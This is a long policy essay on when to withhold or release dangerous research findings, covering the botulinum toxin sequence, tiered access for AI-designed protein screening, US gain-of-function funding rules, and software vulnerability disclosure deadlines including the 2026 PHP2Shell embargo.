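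Federal officials had been asking Arnon to share more. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014) reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first requested the bacterial strain in 2011, so that it could test the government's stock of antitoxin, and received it only in January 2014. Other researchers could not check whether the toxin was new. A German scientist asked for at least part of the sequence, which would have improved diagnostic tests. Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. The journal's editors said they had never meant to keep the information from reputable scientists and had expected the authors to share it.

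Once the CDC had the strain, its tests in mice and nerve cells showed that the existing antitoxin worked. The toxin was a hybrid of two known types. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who knew of the early results, published the sequence in December 2014. A week later NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported the CDC's conclusion, and the full study followed in June 2015. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, guessed that the California team had used an older and weaker antitoxin, according to CIDRAP News.

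The botulinum restriction ended because the reason for it had gone, which is less clear in the H5N1 case. The authors and editors had said in advance what would end the secrecy, and their condition depended on a fact that a laboratory could test. Scientists who had not imposed the restriction did the testing, and the sequence was published soon afterwards. With H5N1, nobody had said in December what evidence would justify full publication, so when several things changed at once, nobody could tell which had been decisive. The fear about botulinum was plausible when Arnon's team announced it, because their own tests supported it, but it was mistaken from the start, because the national stockpile already held the antitoxin that worked.

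But the secrecy delayed the discovery that it was unnecessary. The sequence came out 11 months after the CDC received the strain. If Arnon had handed the strain over in 2011, the CDC might well have finished its tests before his papers appeared. A condition for ending secrecy is therefore much less useful if the person keeping the secret also controls the evidence needed to meet it. Lewis and colleagues write that the restriction also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. They thought the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, which strengthened the case for sharing the data with at least some people.

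Paul Keim, a former chair of the NSABB, praised the authors for noticing the danger and the journal for publishing the warning, but he thought the authors should have shared the strain earlier and the sequence in confidence. Other scientists had to work out the sequence again before the wider research community could use it. Keim suggested that a third party with no stake in the research could hold such data, or that a sunset clause could require its eventual release.

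### Tiered access in 2025

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper under an arrangement much like the one Keim had proposed. The project, led by Microsoft, examined how companies that make DNA to order screen those orders for dangerous sequences. In computer-based tests, AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins, such as the poison ricin, that the screening software missed. As in the coordinated disclosure of a software flaw, the researchers worked on fixes in confidence with the companies and other partners, and published only when the fixes were in wide use. Even with the fixes, four common screening tools still missed an average of 3 per cent of potentially dangerous sequences, according to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*, so the details could still have helped an attacker.

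The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity organizations, which disagreed about how much to publish. The team settled on tiered access, in which the paper is public but readers must apply for the sensitive data and software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the system. It resolves several questions that had made redacting the bird flu papers unworkable in 2012 or had caused difficulties with the botulinum sequence.

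| Earlier problem | Arrangement in 2025 |
|---|---|
| No agency would run a sharing system | The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, runs it with money from a Microsoft endowment |
| No agreed test of who should have access | Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee decides |
| No way to keep shared details confidential | Users sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms |
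| The discoverer decided which scientists could see the data | IBBIS handles requests as a third party |
| Secrecy could last indefinitely | IBBIS can release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted body can take over if IBBIS closes |

The arrangement would have suited the botulinum sequence well. Only a few specialist laboratories needed the data, and a neutral committee could have overruled a discoverer who was reluctant to share. The condition for release was also clear, because people could not easily disagree about whether an antitoxin protects mice. IBBIS's condition, that the risk has subsided, is vaguer and easier to dispute.

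The system would have been less useful for H5N1. Health and veterinary officials in many countries needed those details, and some might have had to act too quickly to wait for a committee to consider their requests. They might also have resented having to ask for results based on viruses their own countries had supplied. The Geneva group thought any such system would require international agreement on security, governance and liability, which a nonprofit cannot provide through contracts with its users. Under the Dutch minister's reading of the law, even sending Fouchier's details to approved readers outside the European Union would have needed an export permit.

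Microsoft's partners had also repaired most of the weakness before the paper came out, so most of those who needed protection could benefit without seeing the sensitive data. That protection still depends on companies using the improved software, and Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) acknowledges that most DNA-synthesis screening remains voluntary and uneven. The flu researchers had no equivalent repair for H5N1. Tiered access also does not address the objection that skilled readers could work out the missing flu details for themselves.

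## Accidents and political pressure: funding rules for gain-of-function research

Tiered access can keep experimental details from people who would misuse them, but it cannot stop a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it. After the dispute over the bird flu papers, critics of such work shifted their focus from publication to funding. The US government paid for many of these gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties. It has changed its rules for them five times since 2014. Laboratory accidents prompted the first change, and the dispute over the origin of COVID-19 led to the last three.

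When a journal withholds a method, the people who know it can still release it later, but when a government refuses to fund an experiment, there may be no result to share or withhold. Refusing funding can prevent accidents as well as misuse, but nobody learns how valuable the result would have been. A funder that stops paying has not reversed an openness commitment, since it never promised to pay. But funding rules affect openness directly when they limit what grant holders may share, or when officials keep their reviews secret.

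### The 2014 accidents and the funding pause

In June 2014 a CDC team treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them, so that colleagues could test a faster way to detect the disease. The team saw no growth on its test plates after a day and sent samples to laboratories with weaker protection. On 13 June, eight days after the work began, a scientist noticed bacteria growing on a plate. The CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff, and nobody fell ill. The bacteria in the samples sent out were probably dead, because they had spent 24 hours in acid, while the material on the plate had spent only ten minutes. In his testimony to Congress, *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC director Frieden mainly blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. The team had also used a virulent strain when a less dangerous one would have been enough.

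The CDC had made another mistake that January, when a scientist contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1. Handling the viruses separately and disinfecting the cabinet in between would have taken at least 90 minutes. The CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) used freezer access records and the scientist's manual sign-out to calculate that the work took at most 51 minutes, and the scientist admitted rushing to a noon meeting. The CDC unknowingly sent the mixture to a government poultry laboratory, which found the H5N1 after chickens died unexpectedly. The laboratory told the CDC team in May, but the agency's leaders did not hear until July. Both laboratories had used the containment that H5N1 requires, and the CDC knew of no human exposure.

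Also in 2014, the NIH reported finding vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. Frieden temporarily stopped all transfers of biological material out of the CDC's high-containment laboratories. The halt closely fitted the accidents, because dangerous material had left, or might have left, two of those laboratories without anyone knowing it was there.

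In October the US government (2014) stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It also asked scientists who already had grants to stop such work voluntarily. The NIH initially identified 18 projects that might be affected. In its published answers to common questions, the government said that the year's accidents had led it to reassess the risks and benefits of this research.

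None of the accidents had involved an enhanced pathogen. The anthrax team was working on a diagnostic method, and the flu scientist was studying natural viruses collected for surveillance. The pause stopped enhancement experiments, which had played no part in the accidents, but exempted surveillance work like the flu scientist's unless it was likely to make a virus more dangerous.

The accidents were still relevant to those experiments because they showed that experienced people in leading laboratories cut corners and report mistakes late, and could do the same with an enhanced virus. But they could not show how dangerous such a virus would be or whether the research was worth the risk. Critics had already raised those questions. In December 2013, 56 scientists asked the president of the European Commission for an analysis of the risks and benefits, according to *Reconsidering the need for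 gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The accidents triggered the pause, but this older dispute determined which research it covered.

### Estimating the risk

It was hard to estimate how often such research might cause a pandemic. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, describes two attempts based on the same records of laboratory infections. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the experiments, and Thomas Inglesby put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each year that one high-containment laboratory operates. They thought the pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. Fouchier allowed for the special precautions in his own H5N1 work and concluded that this work would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years.

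A small yearly risk adds up across laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites a count of 14 laboratories working in 2017 on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, these laboratories together would have a 1.4 to 13 per cent chance of starting a pandemic within ten years. If Fouchier's rate applied to each of them, the chance would be about one in 240 million. The disagreement is largely about how much the extra precautions help, and records of ordinary laboratory infections cannot settle it.

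The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific to study the risks and benefits independently. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a yearly chance of 0.002 to 0.1 per cent that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic. It judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), by Ritterson and Casagrande of Gryphon, then called for basic research on laboratory safety.

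### The 2017 framework and its secret reviews

The government had hoped to finish within a year but took about three. In 2017 it resumed funding on the condition that a health department panel first weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments. The pause was always going to end when the government adopted a new policy, whether or not laboratories had become safer. The botulinum researchers, by contrast, had set a condition that a laboratory could test.

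Critics could not tell how well the new system worked because the government did not explain its decisions. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reported that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. This could mean the proposals were sound or the panel was lenient. Publishing the panel's reasons, with any dangerous details removed, would have helped outsiders judge. The framework also did not cover some research. When a Boston University study caused controversy in 2022, the university said the rules did not apply because the government had not funded it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

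### COVID-19 and the rules of 2024 and 2025

Some people think scientists may have engineered the virus that causes COVID-19, while others think the evidence points to spread from wild or farmed animals, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) explains. The US government had funded experiments that altered bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Those viruses were only distantly related to the COVID-19 virus, so the experiments alone do not explain the pandemic. But concern about them helped prompt new rules in May 2024, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

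The 2024 policy required special review of more studies, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have covered. It also let the agencies that funded research decide which experiments needed the strictest review. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky work. Britschgi writes that the Trump administration suspended the policy before it took effect.

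In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy. Political pressure is easy to see here, because Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had both asserted that this kind of research created the COVID-19 virus. At the signing, Bhattacharya said the research "does not protect us from pandemics" and might cause one by accident.

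That July the NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Almost none involved viruses, although a viral pandemic had inspired the restriction. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed gain-of-function research, accused NIH staff responsible for virology of failing to report dozens of projects that met the order's definition. The White House missed its September deadline for the permanent policy by more than ten months.

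### The policy of July 2026

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the earlier frameworks. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

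1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life;
2. disrupting a helpful immune response or making a vaccine less effective;
3. making the agent resist useful drugs or other protective measures, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
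6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

The seven outcomes alone would cover much of ordinary microbiology, such as growing drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance develops. The second half of the definition has to exclude such work, but it is vague, covering any substantially negative effect on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Earlier rules relied on lists of pathogens, which were easier to apply but could miss new threats. Lipsitch said the government could implement the new policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

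| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, in any country | Prohibited |
| Work that could potentially produce one of the seven outcomes and do serious harm | Allowed after review to ensure that it does not meet the definition |
| Life sciences research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and the local oversight |

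Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and become ineligible for life sciences grants for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work, but institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report any that meets the definitions.

A single review body replaces the health department's panel. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their projects are not potentially dangerous. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up, its members include officials, and it only makes recommendations. It therefore falls short of the separate commission that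 Ehrlich wanted after the H5N1 dispute. It should still be more open than the old panel, although it can leave sensitive information out of its reports.

The policy does not ban publication. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's aims but says the policy is not meant to impede publishing. Journals "should consider" special review procedures for potentially dangerous work, and editors could examine such manuscripts more strictly. Universities must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security.

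Grant conditions are firmer. A scientist whose project goes to the review body must follow a risk-reduction plan, which may include controls on sharing information, such as warning journals before submitting a manuscript. The government could use such conditions to restrict openness without classifying the research, as the NSF did when it made Adleman's cryptography grant subject to review before publication. The policy's definition of harm to society also includes information hazards, so officials could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what others might learn from it.

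### From accidents to a ban

The argument that laboratory accidents justify a funding ban depends on four premises: accidents happen even in good laboratories, an accident with an enhanced pathogen could start a pandemic, the experiments offer too little benefit to justify that risk, and refusing to fund them works better than making laboratories safer.

Ample evidence shows that good laboratories have accidents. Besides the 2014 cases, accidents in three laboratories infected six people with SARS in 2003 and 2004, according to *Biosecurity in an age of open science*. The article names human error as the leading cause of such accidents. It is also plausible that a laboratory could start a pandemic. The same article says that the 1977 influenza epidemic probably came from Soviet vaccine trials or a laboratory release, because the strain had last circulated in the 1950s. That virus caused an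 epidemic without being enhanced, so the case supports the ban on reconstructing extinct agents more directly than the ban on creating more transmissible ones.

A serious possibility of a future accident is enough to make the case for the ban, whether or not COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and the policy's 12 pages never mention COVID-19. But the case would be stronger if the pandemic began with the escape of an enhanced virus, because the danger would no longer be hypothetical. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States. On that assumption, Gryphon's estimates imply a worldwide chance of between 0.08 and 4 per cent per decade that an accident would cause a pandemic. Proof that an accident had already caused one would make the low end hard to believe.

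If researchers had instead collected a natural virus and it had escaped, the lesson would be to improve safety or collect fewer viruses, not to ban enhancement. In October 2026, the NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said conflicted with its mission (SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026)). If the virus spread naturally from animals, COVID-19 does not directly support the ban on enhancement, and it makes research that might help with the next outbreak look more valuable.

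The main disagreement is over whether enhancement experiments provide that help. The 56 scientists wrote in 2013 that there was little evidence that such work could help evaluate drugs, because only clinical trials show whether a drug works. In response to the 2026 policy, the American Society for Microbiology said that shutting down such broadly defined research would weaken the country's response to infectious disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The suspended tuberculosis projects support the society's concern about breadth, but they do not show that making a flu virus more transmissible has benefits that safer methods could not provide.

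The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. The 2014 accidents support his view, since written procedures, better checks and clearer reporting rules would have addressed their causes. In August, the NIH (2026) proposed a draft policy along these lines, which would extend its laboratory safety rules to all biohazards. Supporters of a ban can answer that no training eliminates human error, and that even a rare mistake is unacceptable if it could kill millions. This is a good argument for banning the few experiments that might create a pandemic virus, but a poor one for banning most work on tuberculosis.

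A federal ban also fails to cover some laboratories where an accident could happen. According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organizations would require legislation, and it can only encourage other countries to stop. If the work moves to private or foreign laboratories, the risk of an accident remains, but American officials lose the power to demand a safety plan or to learn what the scientists found.

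## Faster attackers: deadlines in vulnerability disclosure

Anyone with a copy of a program can search it for flaws, so refusing to fund the search would not stop people from finding dangerous ones. People in computer security have instead argued about how long a finder should keep a flaw secret. The usual answer has moved from open-ended secrecy to immediate publication and then to a fixed delay. In 2026 some researchers argued that attackers with AI had made that delay too long.

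### From CERT's secrecy to a 45-day limit

CERT began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, soon after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disabled thousands of computers. In its first years, CERT took reports of security flaws in confidence, passed them to the software's maker and usually published an advisory only when there was a fix. It told administrators what to install but explained little about the flaw. A maker could therefore keep its customers uninformed indefinitely by not fixing the flaw.

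In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list for detailed discussion of security holes, including how to exploit them. Its members thought vendors ignored private reports and intruders often knew of the flaws already. They favored publishing the details, which they called full disclosure, so that customers could protect themselves and publicity would embarrass the vendor into fixing the flaw. The list also made CERT's secrecy less effective, because someone who found a flaw and lost patience could now reach thousands of administrators with one message.

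In October 2000 CERT adopted the 45-day disclosure deadline that it still uses, though it refused to distribute attack code. Its stated aim was to balance the public's need to know against software makers' need for time. No single event explains the date of this reversal towards openness, but competition from Bugtraq is the most plausible cause, because keeping flaws secret while others published them protected neither the makers nor their customers.

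### "Information anarchy" and the settlement

A year later, Microsoft tried to reverse this change in custom. In October 2001, Scott Culp, who managed its security response centre, published an essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He blamed security researchers for publishing instructions that helped people write five worms that had recently damaged networks, including Code Red and Nimda. He argued that administrators did not need to know how an attack worked to install a patch.

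Code Red supports only part of his case. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about a month before the worm spread, so secrecy before the patch had worked, and the damage came from machines whose owners had not installed the patch. That is a reason to withhold details for a while after a patch is released, but not to let the software's maker decide when, or whether, to write one. Microsoft also had an obvious interest in fewer public reports about its products.

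In November 2001 Microsoft and five security companies proposed a group whose members would wait 30 days before publishing details of flaws. Many independent researchers distrusted a rule written largely by the companies whose flaws they found. The dispute resumed in June 2010, when Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it. Google's security team then proposed a 60-day limit for critical flaws. Microsoft stopped using the phrase "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who disagreed was irresponsible, and adopted "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Both companies now accepted that researchers should tell the maker first, but they still disagreed about deadlines, which Microsoft's version did not include.

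### Project Zero's changing rule

Google's Project Zero, set up in 2014, gave software makers 90 days to fix the flaws it reported. The team could publish details as soon as a fix was released, and it published after 90 days even if there was no fix. In January 2015 it released details of a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch. Microsoft complained that this felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'".

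The next month Project Zero added a grace period of up to 14 days for makers whose patches were nearly ready, and stopped setting deadlines on weekends and American public holidays. It could probably be lenient without much harm, because makers were already fixing most flaws on time. Of the 154 flaws they had fixed, 85 per cent were fixed within 90 days, rising to 95 per cent for the 73 reported and fixed since October 2014.

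In 2020 Project Zero revised its policy to wait the full 90 days by default before publishing details, even when a fix came early. Makers were by then meeting the deadline for 97.7 per cent of reports, but Project Zero thought that some had rushed out narrow fixes that attackers could get around. Makers also objected that details appeared before users had installed the patch. Under the new policy, users would have 70 days to install a patch released on day 20, but only seven to install one released on day 83.

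When the team revised the rule again in 2021, it reported that this incentive had not significantly changed how fast makers produced patches. The new rule, called the 90+30 policy, separated the time for writing a fix from the time for installing it. Google Project Zero's current policy gives two examples, patches released on days 47 and 83. The table applies the earlier rules to the same dates.

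| Rule | Details public if fixed on day 47 | If fixed on day 83 | If unfixed on day 90, with no grace period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2019 | From day 47 | From day 83 | Day 90 |
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Since 2021 | Day 77 | Day 113 | Day 90 |

If the maker gets a grace period and releases a patch by day 104, the team now publishes details on day 120. A patch released on day 104 therefore gives users 16 days to install it instead of 30. When attackers are already using a flaw against users, the maker has seven days to fix it, with a possible three-day grace period. The team still waits before publishing details of a patched flaw. If the maker releases the patch during the grace period, the team publishes details on day 37.

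These revisions all kept the promise to publish, since each retained a date that outsiders could check. Allowing 30 days after a patch does partly accept Culp's argument, because the worms he cited had spread among people who were slow to install fixes. In 2021, Project Zero expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days the following year, but it did not. By its own count, average repair times had meanwhile fallen from about 80 days to 52 over three years. Makers may have learned to work faster under a deadline, or they may have given priority to reports from Google. There is no similar set of flaws reported without deadlines for comparison, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

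In July 2025 the team became more open at the start of the process. Under a trial rule, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it announces which maker and product are affected, when it sent the report and when the 90 days end, but no technical details. Willis, who announced the trial for Project Zero, explained that a fix often stalls between companies. The maker of a chip or driver may finish a patch that phone manufacturers then take months to include in their own products, and users stay exposed until then. With the notice, those manufacturers know to ask for the fix.

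Willis acknowledged that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to makers with no such customers, but said such cases were now a minority. He also denied that the notices would help attackers, calling each one "an alert, not a blueprint". That assurance depended on flaws being hard to find from a product's name alone, and by 2026 finding them that way had become much easier.

### Do deadlines make people safer?

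The best-known evidence that publication speeds up repairs comes from Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang's *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to estimate the chance that a vendor that had not yet released a patch would do so on a given day. Disclosure made this nearly two and a half times as likely. Vendors responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly when someone other than CERT had published, and open-source vendors were faster than the rest. The study is observational, so the flaws that finders chose to publish may have differed from the others in ways the records did not capture, but a second dataset gave consistent results.

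*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used Symantec's records of files that appeared on 11 million computers between 2008 and 2012 to check whether malicious files linked to known flaws had been circulating before the flaws became public. It found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously identified as such. These attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, mostly against very few machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

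The two results are compatible, although each can be quoted in support of a different side of the disclosure argument. Arora and colleagues measured how long flaws stay unpatched, while Bilge and Dumitraş measured how frequent attacks become. If a maker's daily chance of finishing a patch is constant, multiplying that chance by 2.5 cuts the average wait to 40 per cent of what it was. Publishing before there is a patch then reduces the total number of attacks only if it makes attacks less than 2.5 times as frequent, and for many flaws the increase is far larger.

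The sum is crude. It includes attacks on machines that are already safe, and it gives the same weight to an early attack on a chosen victim as to a later one that hits computers at random. It also leaves out attacks on people who have not installed the patch. Still, it shows why a deadline can work better than secrecy or immediate publication. A maker that expects publication has a reason to hurry while most attackers still don't know about the flaw. The threat works only if finders sometimes publish before a patch is ready, which exposes the customers of the slowest makers to attack.

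### Microsoft's early warnings to Chinese firms

Coordinated disclosure also depends on everyone who is told about a flaw early keeping it secret. Since 2008, Microsoft has used its Active Protections Program to tell selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day.

In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The first known attempts came on 7 July, a day before Microsoft's patch, so the attackers could not have learned of the flaws by studying the patch. Members of the programme had received notices in the two weeks before the patch. Microsoft attributed attacks to Chinese groups, two of them linked to the state, and investigated whether a member had leaked the information. Bloomberg reported in August that Microsoft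 had restricted the programme. Companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China, would no longer receive sample attack code, only a general written description when the patch came out.

The suspicion was reasonable because Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft had expelled a Chinese member in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement. But Microsoft has not publicly established that a leak occurred in 2025. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest that May, so other skilled people knew where to look and may have found the flaws themselves.

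Microsoft narrowed the programme's scope without ending it. The restriction fits the stated reason quite closely, since it depends on whether a company has a legal duty to inform a government. It can deny attackers only the few days' head start before a patch appears, because afterwards anyone can examine the patch. The affected companies' customers lose those same days of protection, without any benefit if the leak came from a member elsewhere or there was no leak.

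### The case against 90 days

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, argued in 2026 that language models had made the usual deadline obsolete. Anand (2026), in *The 90 day disclosure policy is dead*, describes the old arrangement as a deal that worked because finding flaws was hard and writing attacks was harder. The Decoder sets out four assumptions on which he thinks it rested:

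1. The finder is probably the only person who knows of the flaw.
2. Anyone else who finds it will also take some time.
3. The maker has a comfortable head start in writing the patch.
4. After the patch appears, attackers need days or weeks to work out an attack from it.

Anand's evidence against the first two comes from the online store, where he was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same flaw. An employee who sorted such reports told him that once somebody uses an AI tool to find a flaw, nearly identical reports follow within days. Anand asks how many others found the flaw and didn't report it.

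Against the third, he cites two flaws in Linux. A security team published the first after an hour-long AI scan, and attackers were using it within days. A week later another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, agreed with Linux distributors to keep a related problem secret for five days. Others had independently found the same class of flaw and published within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. For the fourth, Anand used a language model to help turn the published patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack. This took 30 minutes, whereas skilled people used to need days.

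He wants makers to treat a critical report as an emergency from the moment it arrives, researchers to insist on shorter deadlines, and administrators to install patches at once instead of waiting for monthly maintenance.

Deadlines did not quite rest on the first assumption, since finders who were sure nobody else knew of a flaw could have waited indefinitely. In 2019, Project Zero cited the overlap between its discoveries and those of attackers as an argument for its policy. Faster rediscovery therefore supports a shorter deadline and does not weaken the case for having one. It is hard to tell how much shorter from three examples chosen to make the point. Many people can easily test a shop's checkout page, so the rate at which they find its flaws may be a poor guide to how quickly flaws are found in a phone's chipset.

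The React example is a stronger objection, but to the 30-day period rather than the 90-day one. Project Zero waits 30 days after a patch is released before explaining the flaw, so that users have time to install the patch. If an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch in half an hour, that delay gives much less protection. Shortening the 90 days would not help, and it could make things worse if makers rushed out incomplete fixes. The PHP flaws of October 2026 tested both parts of the argument.

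### The PHP embargo

PHP is a programming language used by roughly 70 per cent of websites. The two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take over a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the maintainers' account. A developer saw the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. Several repairs were possible, but each risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a repair. Nobody had shown that an intruder could exploit the flaw, and the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

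Many more people were involved in what followed, according to *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026), *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) and *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reports a working attack. OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
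| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard, which distributes software, that something is coming in PHP. It finds the same problem that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details. An Amazon decoy server records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | The flaws' reference numbers spread online at about 15:00. PHP brings its release forward by a day. Calif mistakenly posts a video of its attack |
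| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP's coordinated release |

The secret lasted 70 days before it spread in public, which is better than Anand's examples would suggest, even though three organizations had reported the flaw and AI tools had made such flaws easier to find. But somebody was already trying the attack on day 67, a day after the hint to Chainguard and while many companies had the details. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew, but the timing makes a leak at least as plausible as an independent discovery.

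The maintainers also needed most of the 70 days. They released the patch on day 71, within Project Zero's limit but 26 days after CERT's 45-day deadline would have passed. They had received OpenAI's last batch of attack routes on day 38, so a patch issued after a month might have left those routes open while showing attackers where to look. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) reports that Dusch, who worked on the response, said missing one of the places where the problem occurred would have forced another release. On the other hand, deadlines exist to prevent delays like the stalled repair of 2024 and 2025, which became urgent only when outsiders proved that the attack was possible.

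PHP publishes source code, and most people install versions that Linux distributors and others have built from it. Those companies needed time to add the fix to their own updates, and firewall companies needed time to write rules to protect sites whose owners were slow to update. Close to 100 companies were taking part by the end, according to Nils Adermann, a Foundation board member.

The forum user who set off the public leak on 20 October had not known of any restriction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP could not release the fix immediately because distributors were still packaging it. Calif deleted its video, but copies circulated, and the Foundation thought the copies had sped up the development of attacks (statement quoted at length in Greig (2026), *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm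 in August*).

### Whether Chainguard broke its word

Chainguard's early release was deliberate. Dan Lorenc, its chief executive, gave three reasons: his staff had found the flaw and built an attack with very little effort, much was already public, and other companies had confirmed attacks in the wild. He said disclosure guidelines permit early release in that case, and that anyone could download the fixed software, not just his customers. Adermann replied that there were no confirmed attacks, only people probing and trying. Lorenc also says he told the group immediately, but Adermann says the PHP team heard nothing.

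In the terms used earlier for reversals, it is unclear whether Chainguard met a condition of its promise or stretched an exception. Amazon recorded several exploitation attempts from about 02:00 on 21 October, and Cloudflare counted thousands in the ten hours before the release. But Amazon could not say whether the attempts would have worked on real systems, and PHP's security team had found no working public attack. Under Project Zero's rule, this would not have counted as an emergency, because the rule requires evidence of active exploitation against real users. Lorenc's exception covered "evidence of active exploits in the wild", as Moussouris quotes him, and a reader could take that to include failed attempts.

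Even on the generous reading, Chainguard's users got the fix only six hours and 19 minutes early. During that time, attackers could examine the fix while everyone else had no patch. By Anand's measure, that was enough time to build a dozen attacks, though nobody has shown that an attacker used Chainguard's software for this purpose. Barnes, who runs news sites for PHP developers, objects that somebody is always probing, so an embargo that ends when probing begins could never hold. Lorenc apologized for the stress he had caused the maintainers but stood by the decision.

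### What the attackers achieved

The traffic after the release looked much like the pattern Bilge and Dumitraş had found. Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and then millions. Public bodies in France and the Netherlands, among others, had taken websites offline to wait for the patch.

Successful attacks were much rarer at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported on 26 October that a researcher had recorded 35 break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to make the attack easy. One security firm withdrew its claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency. But attempts were still increasing, and 171 of the more than 600 addresses one laboratory was watching had moved from probing to sending attack code.

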